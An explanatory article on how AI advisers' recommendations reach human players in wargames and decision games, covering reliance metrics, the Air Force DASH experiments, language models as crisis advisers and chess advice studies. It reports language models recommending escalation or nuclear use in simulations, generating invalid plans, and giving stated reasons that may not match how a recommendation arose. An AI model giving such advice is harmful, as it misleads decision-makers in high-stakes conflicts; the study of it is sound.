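# How AI recommendations are presented to human players in wargames and decision games

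## What does an AI adviser do in a wargame, and how is its influence measured?

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the simulated consequences. It may be played with a map and counters or in a computer program, and may involve a few officers or hundreds of people. In some games, an AI adviser recommends actions to a player, who decides what to do. Such an adviser is a kind of decision-support system, the military and professional term for software that analyses information and may recommend actions. Researchers want to know whether the advice changed what players did, and whether the change was for the better.

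### Wargames and decision games

Every wargame has three elements, according to Allied Command Transformation's introductory *NATO Wargaming Handbook*. Players make their own decisions. They face some obstacle, often an opposing team, but it can also be scarce resources or missing information. They then learn the consequences of their decisions and have to respond. Wargamers call the process of determining those consequences adjudication. Experts may judge the result, the players may agree on a likely one, or a rulebook or computer model may determine it.

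Much of the evidence on AI advice comes from decision games, a wider class than wargames that includes any game or simulated task in which the outcomes of a player's choices are scored or judged. Chess is one example, although Allied Command Transformation treats it as a hobby game because it offers no insight into present-day conflicts. Other examples are a game set in a restaurant, with an adviser named the "Dining Guru", and a simulated task of identifying aircraft.

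Armed forces run wargames to teach the players or to learn from them. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined analytic wargames, which the Pentagon uses to inform decisions about plans, warfighting concepts and equipment. Unlike a military exercise, a wargame does not move real forces. Computer simulation mostly produces numbers, while a wargame shows the part of a problem that depends on human judgement, including bad judgement. British officials use wargames in a similar way, and the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub reports in *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* that its work directly informed the UK Strategic Defence Review.

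Wargaming is also a routine step in planning. *Enhancing Wargaming with Artificial Intelligence* (Prymirenko, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff officers draw up several courses of action, play them through to find their strengths and weaknesses, compare them, and submit them for approval. A course of action is a plan stating which forces do what, when and where, and advice in military planning usually takes this form.

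Researchers also use wargames because they cannot stage a real crisis for an experiment. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models make military decisions, relies on wargaming for this reason. It also cites Emery's 2021 hypothesis that very abstract, computer-assisted games tend to produce more escalation because they hide the ethical consequences of conflict. If Emery is right, a player's readiness to accept aggressive advice may depend partly on how abstract the game is.

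### Adviser, opponent or umpire

Most of the recent publicity about AI in wargames concerns programs that play. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a US Marine Corps competition against an AI-commanded force, scheduled to run from December 2026 to April 2027. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports on a game with AI players about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. Neither game includes a program that recommends moves to a human who then chooses. The Marine Corps competitors also get a separate language-model tool for discussing their strengths and weaknesses, but they use it after a game, too late for it to influence their decisions in that game.

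Software can also help run or study a game. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, the largest wargame the US Naval War College has held. Modelling and simulation drove the game's adjudication, and staff tried out AI tools for analysing the game while it was under way.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a trial in Norway in which staff assessed language models as umpire, player's assistant, independent commander of a faction and scenario writer. When the AI played a whole game alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When it worked with people, it taught the rules well but was weaker at applying them accurately. Its compliance improved considerably after staff rewrote the rules in a structured format, though the centre gives no error rates to show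 by how much. These results are a concern for anyone designing an adviser, because a recommendation can read well and still break the rules of the game.

Allied Command Transformation holds that human players must make the decisions in a wargame. If an automated system makes them, the activity is computer-assisted analysis. A game with an AI adviser formally still counts as a wargame, because the player decides whether to follow the advice. But a player might carry out every recommendation without thinking about it, and only a record of behaviour would show that the system was in effect making the decisions.

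According to Prymirenko and colleagues, an AI adviser can help players in two ways during a game. It can answer questions about the rules, such as how overcast weather affects air operations, which spares players hours of study. It can also predict the results of possible actions and recommend one. They hope that practising with these predictions and recommendations in the safety of a game will build trust between commanders and the AI that supports them. They base their argument on the literature, without an experiment, and leave open whether more trust would lead to better decisions.

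### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a player's reported belief that the adviser is reliable, which researchers measure by questionnaire. Acceptance is behaviour, and the acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that the player carries out. Either can be high while the other is low. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them, and that people who distrust a system may have to use it anyway.

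Neither measure reflects whether the advice was good. Researchers address this with the concept of appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured any of these objectively and found 22 published since 2018, most from 2023 or later. They excluded several others that had measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

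Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice, or to fail to act because the automation gave no alert. A player might send aircraft to the wrong target on the program's recommendation, or ignore an approaching ship because no warning came up. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. Raees and Papangelis connect over-reliance with a belief that the system is superior, and under-reliance with confidence in one's own ability or a low opinion of the system. A single bad acceptance or refusal is weak evidence of either tendency, since the player may have had a sensible reason for it.

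### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the player can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Suppose two players each face 100 decisions. Each decision has two options, only one of which is correct, and the adviser recommends the correct one in 80 cases. A player who rejects wrong advice therefore always chooses the correct option.

| Outcome | Resulting decision | Player A | Player B |
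|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | Correct | 68 | 50 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong | 12 | 30 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | Wrong | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | Correct | 18 | 0 |
| **Recommendations accepted** | | **70** | **70** |
| **Correct decisions** | | **86** | **50** |

Both players have an acceptance rate of 70%. Player A makes 68 + 18 = 86 correct decisions, six more than the adviser would have made alone. Player B makes 50, the average result of tossing a coin. With 70 acceptances, the number of correct decisions is 90 minus twice the number of wrong recommendations accepted, so it can range from 50 to 90, and B's result is the worst possible. A player who accepted 70 recommendations at random and rejected the rest would average 62 correct decisions.

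A player who accepted all 100 recommendations would make 80 correct decisions without using any judgement. So when the adviser is accurate, a good final score doesn't prove that the player relied on it appropriately, because the player may simply be complying.

These measures depend on knowing which advice was right, which is often hard to establish in a wargame. Raees and Papangelis note that the measures come mostly from classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. There is no fixed correct answer for how to defend a strait, so the researcher has to use an expert panel, a simulation or the result of the game. The result is a poor guide on its own because a sound plan can fail through bad luck. Players can also accept only part of a plan. If a commander takes the recommended route but changes the timing, the researcher needs to have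 decided beforehand how to count that choice. With more than two options, a player can also rightly reject bad advice and then pick something just as bad.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

Even a complete and accurate record of the four outcomes does not show whether the advice changed the player's decision. If the adviser recommends holding a bridge and the player holds it, the player may have already intended to do so.

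In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same briefings and menus of three to six actions that groups of students had received in four crisis simulations. The students had played these simulations in US graduate programmes, on subjects ranging from Greenland to a wildfire. The models gave the students no advice, so the results are a useful measure of how often players and an AI could choose the same action without any influence, although the study had a different purpose. Depending on the model, choices matched in about 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and about 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Agreement was highest in the wildfire scenario and lowest in the Arctic one.

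If those models had been advisers, a careless analyst could have reported that players "followed" the best-matching one more than half the time. There is also no standard rate of coincidental agreement to subtract, because the rate varied by model, scenario and round.

A player and an adviser are more likely to agree independently when there are only two options, because they then make the same choice whenever both are wrong. If the player is right 70% of the time unaided, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong in 6% (0.3 × 0.2). They will therefore agree in 62% of cases before the player sees any recommendation.

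### Separating influence from coincidence

The most common remedy is to record the player's choice before and after the advice appears, as 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. Suppose that player A had worked this way, and that A's first choice already matched the recommendation in 59 of the 70 cases that count as acceptances. A's acceptance rate would still be 70%, but the advice would have visibly changed only 11 decisions. If ten of those changes corrected a mistake and one abandoned a correct choice, the advice raised A's score from 77 to 86.

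Recording the player's first choice also allows more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a player who started out wrong switched to the right answer when the adviser was right. A did so in 10 of 22 cases, or 45%, and stuck with the wrong choice in the other 12. Relative self-reliance is how often a player who started out right kept that choice when the adviser was wrong. A did so in 18 of 19 cases. By these measures, A's weakness is stubbornness, which the original acceptance rate did not show.

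Asking players for a first choice makes them think the problem through before they see any advice, which many would not do in an ordinary game, and they may then be reluctant to change their answer. Some of those who do switch would have done so on a second look without any advice. Counting switches also misses any players who keep their choice but become much more confident in it.

Another approach is to hide the advice until the player asks for it. Researchers can then record each request and rule out influence on decisions where the player never asked. A request does not show that the advice influenced the decision, because the player may have ignored it. Players probably also ask more often when a decision is difficult, so comparing decisions made with and without a request partly compares hard problems with easy ones.

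Randomisation separates the influence of advice from agreement that would have occurred anyway. The researcher randomly selects which players or decisions receive advice, while the program generates a recommendation in every case and hides it from the control group. If unadvised players choose the hidden recommendation 62% of the time and advised players choose it 74% of the time, the advice accounts for the 12-point difference, apart from chance variation. Comparing how often the two groups decide correctly shows whether the advice helped. The result is an average, so it does not identify which players or decisions the advice changed.

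Large wargames are badly suited to measuring an AI adviser's influence by comparing play with and without it. Global 21 had more than 700 participants and lasted nine 20-hour days, so running it dozens of times is hardly practical. Allied Command Transformation also warns that no two wargames are alike. One early decision changes every position that follows, so advised and unadvised players soon face different problems. Controlled evidence therefore comes mainly from short, repeatable decision games, and often from people with no military background. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers.

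When the judgement is a number rather than a choice, researchers can measure how far the player moved. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a player expects a convoy to need 20 hours to reach a port, the adviser estimates 30, and the player settles on 26. The weight of advice is (26 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.6, so the player moved 60% of the way to the adviser's estimate. A weight of 0 means the player did not move, and 1 means the player fully adopted the advice. A negative weight means the player moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means the player moved past it. If the player's first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded. As with acceptance, a high weight does not necessarily mean a better estimate. If the convoy in fact takes 22 hours, the player's error has grown from two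 hours to four.

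## How does an AI adviser turn a game position into advice on the screen?

An AI adviser usually reads the state of the game, lists possible actions, evaluates them, selects some and displays the result for the player to accept or reject. The player sees only that result, and cannot pick from the screen an option that the program dropped earlier.

### From game state to shortlist

A player might have to destroy an enemy radar within the hour. To give advice, the program first needs a description of the game in a form it can process: each unit's position, fuel and weapons, the weather, the time remaining, and the rules of engagement, which specify when a force may fire. Errors in this description carry through to the advice. If the cloud cover is missing, the program may recommend a weapon whose guidance doesn't work through cloud.

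The program then lists candidate actions. Six aircraft, four weapons and five routes give 120 combinations, before adding tankers, jamming aircraft or a second strike. Most are useless, so the program has to filter them. The US Air Force's Transformational Model divides battle management into separate decisions, and one of its functions, Perceive Actionable Entity, does this filtering. According to an Air Force announcement carried by MilitarySpot, the function determines which actions toward a unit or other entity, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, are "possible, permissible and desirable". A strike on the radar is possible if an aircraft can reach the radar, permissible if the rules of engagement allow the strike, and desirable if it serves the commander's goals.

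To compare the remaining options, a program can give each one a score. A very simple formula for the radar would be

score = (chance of success × value of the radar) − (chance of losing the aircraft × value of the aircraft).

Suppose the radar is worth 100 points and an aircraft 150. A direct attack has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of losing the aircraft, so it scores 80 − 30 = 50. A long-range shot has a 60% chance of success and a 2% chance of loss, so it scores 60 − 3 = 57, and the program recommends it. If the commander values the aircraft at only 100 points, the direct attack scores 60 and the long-range shot 58, so the program recommends the direct attack instead. The two options score equally when the aircraft is worth about 111 points. The enemy and the weapons are the same in each case, so a player who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether it reflects the facts of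 the game or someone's view of what an aircraft is worth.

In a simple game such as the restaurant game, the "Dining Guru" only needs to compare the points that each choice is likely to earn. Most wargames last several moves, so the program has to look ahead. It can simulate the enemy's possible replies to each action, its own side's responses to those, and so on, then score the resulting positions. The advice then depends on what the designer assumed about the enemy. A program that always assumes the most damaging reply will favour cautious plans, while one that averages over likely replies will recommend riskier ones.

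*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a system that searches for courses of action in ground combat and simulates their outcomes. In some scenarios it can finish a full analysis in the time a commander has. For others, the paper suggests an "anytime" algorithm, which always has a usable answer and improves it as time allows. A player who looks after ten seconds may therefore see a different first choice from one who waits a minute. The paper leaves open how to group the results so that a decision-maker can take them in. Grouping matters because the five highest-scoring results can easily be one plan with five slightly different start times.

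### Calculated advice and written advice

A language model can produce advice without any explicit score. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the prompt and the text so far. *COA-GPT* (2024) prompts a language model with excerpts from military doctrine, expert knowledge and the constraints a plan must respect, and the model writes military courses of action from these. A game designer can also instruct a model to act as a staff officer or a member of a president's security council. The model takes the situation and the commander's wishes in ordinary language, so nobody has to convert "avoid alarming the neighbours" into points.

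A program that searches for the best score can show the player each plan's estimated chance of success and expected losses, and the best plan's lead over the runner-up. In the radar example, it could also show that its choice depends on valuing an aircraft at more than 111 points. It cannot show considerations missing from its formula, such as how an ally would react to the strike. A score of 57 against 50 also looks precise even if the 60% chance of success used to calculate it is a guess.

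A language model can write a case for its plan that mentions the ally, describes what might go wrong, and gives reasons for choosing it over another option. But the text is not a record of a calculation, so a stated 60% chance that a strike will succeed may have no simulation behind it, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. A player who asks the same question twice may get two different plans, because these models usually generate text partly at random.

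Designers can combine the two methods. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) points to language models for generating courses of action and wargaming platforms for evaluating them. If a language model proposed the plans and a simulation tested them, the player would at least have a calculated estimate alongside the written argument. PHOLUS, an adviser for the board game Diplomacy, uses both strategic planning and a language model to recommend moves and messages.

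### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI advisers in a series of wargames in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It tested them on its battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force write much of the software during each event, while the battle managers sit nearby and tell them what is wrong with it.

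In the first round, in April 2025, US and Canadian personnel worked through one combat scenario in the usual way and then a similar one with the software, which helped them identify possible actions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* gives the Air Force's initial results. With the software, the staff made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and had three times as many valid solutions. Software errors were on a par with human ones. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the staff did the run without AI first, or from any difference in difficulty between the scenarios.

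DASH-2, in July 2025, dealt with a step called "match effectors", or choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. One battle manager told DefenseScoop, in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, that a single task may need weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. The scenario also included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities, which many of the Air Force operators had little experience with. When a task arrived, the software displayed a ranked list of options, often with the reasons for the ranking, and the battle manager chose from it.

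Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the experiments, said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute. The wait for a set of plans was 120 times shorter. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, said that recommendations came sixteen times faster. These ratios cannot all measure the same thing. The eight seconds also cover only the time the software took to generate the plans, which an operator still has to read and check.

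Two of the companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. In practice, operators have to rely mostly on the software's ranking, and would probably never look at a good option in 200th place. According to Ohlund, the software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation.

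Some of the plans would not have worked. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave The War Zone the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. A tired operator could easily miss such a fault, because the aircraft, the weapon and the target all look reasonable on the screen. The Air Force still rated the software about as accurate overall as people. One company's program gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

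In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the software had to generate whole courses of action, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting forces. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, alongside seven software teams. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best program reached 97%.

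That result compares the best program with the overall human figure, and the account gives no validity figures for the other programs. Ohlund listed further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and put them under time pressure. Because of security rules, everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the data that operators normally use. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but operators had to remember it all, while the company behind the 97% result had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. Ohlund added that none of the programs was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of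 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Cloud was the problem in the example of a faulty plan from DASH-2, so the 97% figure is weak evidence that this kind of error had been fixed.

All these percentages measure the quality of the options, not how often operators accepted, changed or ignored the software's first choice. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the final demonstrations of DASH-2 compared people working alone with people using the software on the speed, quantity and quality of their results. Air Force researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork. Neither her account nor the one for DASH-3 gives an acceptance rate. The DASH-3 account includes testimony from an operator,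 First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic and came to trust the software more. She described some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps in an experiment called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one program recommends possible actions against a target, another ranks the capabilities suited to each action, and a third adds the support that the leading options need from start to finish. The programs in each run came from different companies, but operators saw the same interface whichever ones were running. One captain recalled that, with the tool, his team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken without it. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple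 AI tools*.

When programs are linked, an error in one can carry through to the next. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right in only about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The operator sees one finished plan and can't tell which program made a mistake unless the display keeps the intermediate results.

Another round followed in July 2026. Henley's U.S. Air Force article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, says the task was to build tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action. A Space Force member led the crew, and the rules of engagement could change during play. Software assessed each run in real time so operators and companies could compare performance with and without the new tools. The article gives no figures for validity or acceptance.

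### Choosing from ten plans when seven of them work

Suppose a program whose recommendations are valid 70% of the time gives a battle manager ten plans. The two figures come from separate statements about DASH-2, so combining them is only an illustration. On average, seven of the plans will be valid and three will not. A human staff that writes three plans with the same error rate will have about two valid plans and one invalid one. The program supplies more good plans and more bad ones, and the operator spends time checking plans instead of writing them.

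If the ranking doesn't indicate which plans work, an operator who picks one without checking it has a 30% chance of failure. Checking lowers that chance, and it falls further the better the operator is at spotting faults. Suppose the operator goes down the list, takes the first plan that passes inspection, and never rejects a workable plan. If the operator catches half of the faulty plans, 70 workable and 15 faulty plans will pass out of every 100 inspected. The chosen plan will then fail in 15 cases out of 85, or about 18% of the time.

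| Share of plans that work | Operator checks nothing | Operator catches half the faulty plans | Operator catches 90% of the faulty plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% fail | 18% fail | 4% fail |
| 90% | 10% fail | 5% fail | 1% fail |
| 97% | 3% fail | 2% fail | 0.3% fail |

An operator who catches nine faults in ten does slightly better with the 70% program than one who catches half does with the 90% program. The operator's skill at checking can therefore matter as much as a large improvement in the software, and operators are most likely to miss the subtle faults that Claude described.

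The calculation assumes that each plan fails independently, which the DASH-2 result suggests is too optimistic. If one correction would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%, a single fault caused more than two-thirds of the program's invalid recommendations. All ten plans might work on a clear day, but under cloud every plan that relies on an infrared sensor would fail. An operator who distrusted the first plan would then gain nothing by moving to a second that relied on the same sensor.

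### Language models as crisis advisers

An expert can say fairly definitely whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target, but it is harder to say whether a president should threaten force. Researchers usually assess a language model's advice in a crisis by comparing it with what human experts recommend.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised a US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where a large number of Chinese militia vessels faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The teams first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. After learning that the president had used it and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the militia, they recommended what to do next. The researchers separately asked three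 OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to simulate teams of human players in the same game. The models' output took the form of advice to a president, but they were not advising a real person.

For 16 of the game's 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, the newest of the three. These counts can overstate how closely the models matched the experts. A model can choose an action as often as the experts do but in different circumstances, and a test with 48 teams can miss a modest difference. The counts also treat all actions as equally important, so a model could match the experts on a dozen minor actions and differ on whether to open fire.

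All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend using the new weapon, though only for automated targeting. After the accident, all three were more likely to recommend increasing domestic arms production. GPT-4's advice to a player would therefore have been more cautious than an expert's about shooting first, but less cautious about relying on an untested weapon.

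Having the model simulate a council does not necessarily give the player a wider range of views, because six simulated advisers who agree are in effect offering one opinion. In the Stanford game, the simulated members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss the problem. Describing all of them as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, made no statistically significant difference to the recommended actions.

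*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game at George Mason University in December 2023 that used a modified version of the Stanford scenario. A committee of human players and a committee simulated by GPT-4 each managed the crisis for the United States, while university staff played China against both. The human players threatened force, imposed wider sanctions, launched cyberattacks and sent escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 was more cautious in this game, favouring high-level diplomacy and mostly defensive measures, although it signalled late in the game that it might escalate. China attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups in the game against GPT-4 and backed down in the game against the human players.

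These games are weak evidence that the cautious advice was worse. There was only one game on each side. The Americans playing China may have reacted as Americans would, and they had not been fully separated from the human committee's discussions. The human committee had itself decided against using force to defend the islands.

The most useful finding for the design of an adviser is that GPT-4 suggested measures the players had not considered, such as evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. The players had concentrated on a few pressing decisions. In the debriefing, they said that they would probably have considered these measures, and often adopted them, if an assistant had suggested them. The game did not test this prediction. GPT-4 also failed to answer some questions, and the staff chose not to repeat them, to keep the game realistic. A player reading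 a long, well-organised list on a screen can easily miss that it does not answer the question they asked.

The Stanford and George Mason games used related scenarios and both included GPT-4, but it came across differently in each. All the models in these games are now several generations old, so what they recommended is a poor guide to what a current model would recommend. How much their advice depended on the set-up is the more lasting concern.

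### How instructions change the advice

The president in the Stanford game told players to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid an escalating crisis with China, in that order of importance. Lamparth and colleagues ran the models with and without this list of priorities. Adding it made GPT-3.5 more likely to recommend firing at Chinese vessels. It made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but no more likely to recommend shooting. Less restrained advice may be a fair reading of a list that puts avoiding escalation last, but it would not have helped a commander who added the list to get more restraint.

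The models also recommended more actions, and more aggressive ones, when prompted to simulate a discussion first than when prompted to state the team's decision directly. Simulating a discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it. Two players with the same game position could therefore see different advice if only one player's interface prompts the model to simulate a discussion.

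Deliberate changes in wording can also make advice less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each version of the game ten times.

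They first varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. They then restored the original temperature and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, instructing the model to write down its private thoughts on "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before acting. The average score was 2.76, 57% below the original, and nuclear actions disappeared. Instructing the model to balance its objectives against the risk of unintended reactions reduced the score by 28%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation, with no instruction to reflect on it, reduced the score by only 8%.

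Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The experiment shows that a user with no technical training can change a model's recommendations considerably, at least with this model and this game. But the researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so we can't tell whether the new recommendations were better. A low escalation score is not enough evidence, because a model that always recommended surrender would also have one. The player could not know that someone had added the 50 words unless the interface displayed them.

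The objective itself may matter more than either change. In the border-dispute game, League and Dawson first let the AI players of Red and Blue set their own agendas. The two states avoided war, and still did so after Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. By contrast, Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations.

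Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead attribute such escalation to language models' training texts, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson accept that a few runs of each version cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and they do not know which difference was responsible. If League and Dawson are right about objectives, a sentence in a language model's prompt can have the same effect as the value of the aircraft in the radar formula. The adviser may recommend a nuclear strike when asked how Red can win the dispute, but talks when asked how Red can get out of the crisis.

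## Should the adviser name a move, offer several, or only flag that a decision matters?

An adviser that has selected a preferred action can show that action, a ranked list, an unordered set of acceptable actions, or only a warning that the player faces an important decision. The designer also chooses whether the advice appears before the player has made a choice, afterwards, or only on request.

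### What each form leaves to the player

In the enemy radar example, the program ranked a long-range shot above a direct attack. If it recommends only the long-range shot, the player only has to accept or refuse it. To judge the shot properly, the player would still have to think of alternatives without help and compare them. A player short of time will probably skip that step, so the main risk of naming a single action is over-reliance. A player who refuses the shot has to start planning from scratch.

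A ranked list shows the player the alternatives. The player can see that the direct attack came a close second, and may know that the commander would happily risk an aircraft to be sure of the radar. The list takes longer to read, and its order still biases the player towards the top options, particularly when it is as long as the lists in the Air Force's DASH-2 wargame. It can also make a poor choice feel careful, because a player who has weighed up five plans may not notice that the best plan isn't among them.

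If the program offers several moves without ranking them, the player has to compare them. The program helps by leaving out bad options, but the player is worse off if it also leaves out a good one. Players may also assume that the options are all about equally good and choose almost at random, even when one is much better than the rest.

A warning that a decision matters leaves all the planning to the player. It cannot steer them towards a particular wrong move, but a weak player may still not find the right one. Players who get used to warnings may also treat every moment without one as routine, which is a form of automation bias.

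### Choosing from a set in a wildfire game

An unranked set of moves worked well in an experiment reported in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). In it, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. The board had healthy, burning and burnt tiles, and players acted by selecting a burning one. In the assisted version, the program faded some of the burning tiles, and players could select only from the others.

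To build the set, an AI agent first scores every possible action, and the program rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The set then contains the best action and any other whose score is within a margin, ε, of it. Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. A margin of 0 leaves the player only the top tile, and so no choice. A margin of 0.1 leaves two tiles, 0.4 leaves three, and 1 leaves all four, as if there were no program. The real program also adds a small random boost to every score except the best one. This makes players' average results change smoothly as the margin changes, so the researchers can look for the best margin by trying a few values and then concentrating on the most promising range.

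Players with the program did about 30% better than players on their own. They also did over 2% better than the AI agent playing alone, although the agent was far better than unassisted players. A player who always followed a single recommendation could only have equaled the agent, so people must have been adding something when they chose among the remaining tiles. Straitouri and colleagues designed the method for situations where the player can see things that the program's description of the game leaves out, which is common in wargames.

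However, the players could not overrule the program, so their acceptance rate was in effect 100%. An adviser in a wargame could show the same set and let the player go outside it, but some players would do so for bad reasons, and the 30% gain might shrink. Enforcing the set would prevent a commander from choosing a plan the program had wrongly discarded.

### The chess experiment

The clearest comparison between naming a move and giving a warning comes from a chess experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, reported in the working paper *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). The experiment included about 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 of the players held official master titles.

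The participants played full games under three conditions. In some games they received action signals, which revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others they received attention signals, which flagged such moments as important without suggesting a move. In the remaining games they had no help. Both signals marked the moment as important, so any difference in their effects comes from revealing the move.

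Both kinds of signal improved play on the flagged move, but action signals helped more, as one would expect when the program gives away the answer. On the moves that followed, which players had to find without help, they played better after an attention signal, but made more mistakes and took longer to decide after an action signal. Over the whole experiment, players did better with either kind of signal than with no help.

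INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, a summary by the researchers themselves, gives the direction of these effects but the size of only one. For expert players, attention signals delivered more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Less experienced players gained less from being told only that a moment was critical, presumably because they often could not find the move themselves. The summary does not quantify the effect of the later mistakes. They could have cancelled anywhere from a little to most of the benefit of the revealed moves, but not all of it, because games with action signals still went better than games without help.

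The researchers call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort and a broken train of thought. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people also tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction. They gave AI predictions too little weight overall, so people can put in less effort even when they don't trust the adviser blindly.

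### When the best move is too hard to follow up

Laziness may not be the only reason players struggled after an action signal. A chess engine chooses its best move on the assumption that perfect moves will follow. Suppose move A would win 95% of the time with perfect play but only 50% of the time for a club player, who will probably miss the follow-up. Move B would win 80% of the time with perfect play and 65% for the club player. The engine would recommend A, but the club player would do better with B.

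In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) built an adviser that would choose B. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online chess games to predict what a player of a given rating would do next and how the game would end. Their method, Valuemax, selects the move with the best expected result if the player then plays as people of that rating usually do. They compared it with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines.

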